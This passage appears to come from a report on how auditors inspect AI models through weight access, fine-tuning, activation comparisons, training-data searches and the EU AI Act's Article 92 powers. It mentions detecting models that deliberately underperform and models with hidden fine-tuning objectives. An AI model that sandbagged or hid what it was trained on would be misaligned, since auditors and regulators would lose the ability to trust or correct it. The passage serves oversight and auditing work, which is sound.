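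An auditor who has the weights can compute her own maps, examine internal vectors and fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning was the most effective way of detecting underperformance in Taylor and colleagues' game. She can also compare the model with a copy from before it was fine-tuned, if she has one. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent used the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning to infer the subject of the fine-tuning. The agent was significantly more accurate than agents that could only send prompts.

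The main evidence for giving auditors access to training data comes from the auditing game by Marks and colleagues, where Anthropic found that searching the data was key to success. Auditors can find factors to test in the data that they would not have guessed from the outputs. They can also check the training objective for a penalty on attention or gradients, although a dishonest developer can falsify both the data and the objective.

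The European Union's AI Act gives regulators a way to obtain some of this access. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the developer's information is not enough. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. These powers have applied since August 2026. The article does not give attention maps, saliency maps or written reasoning any special weight as evidence.
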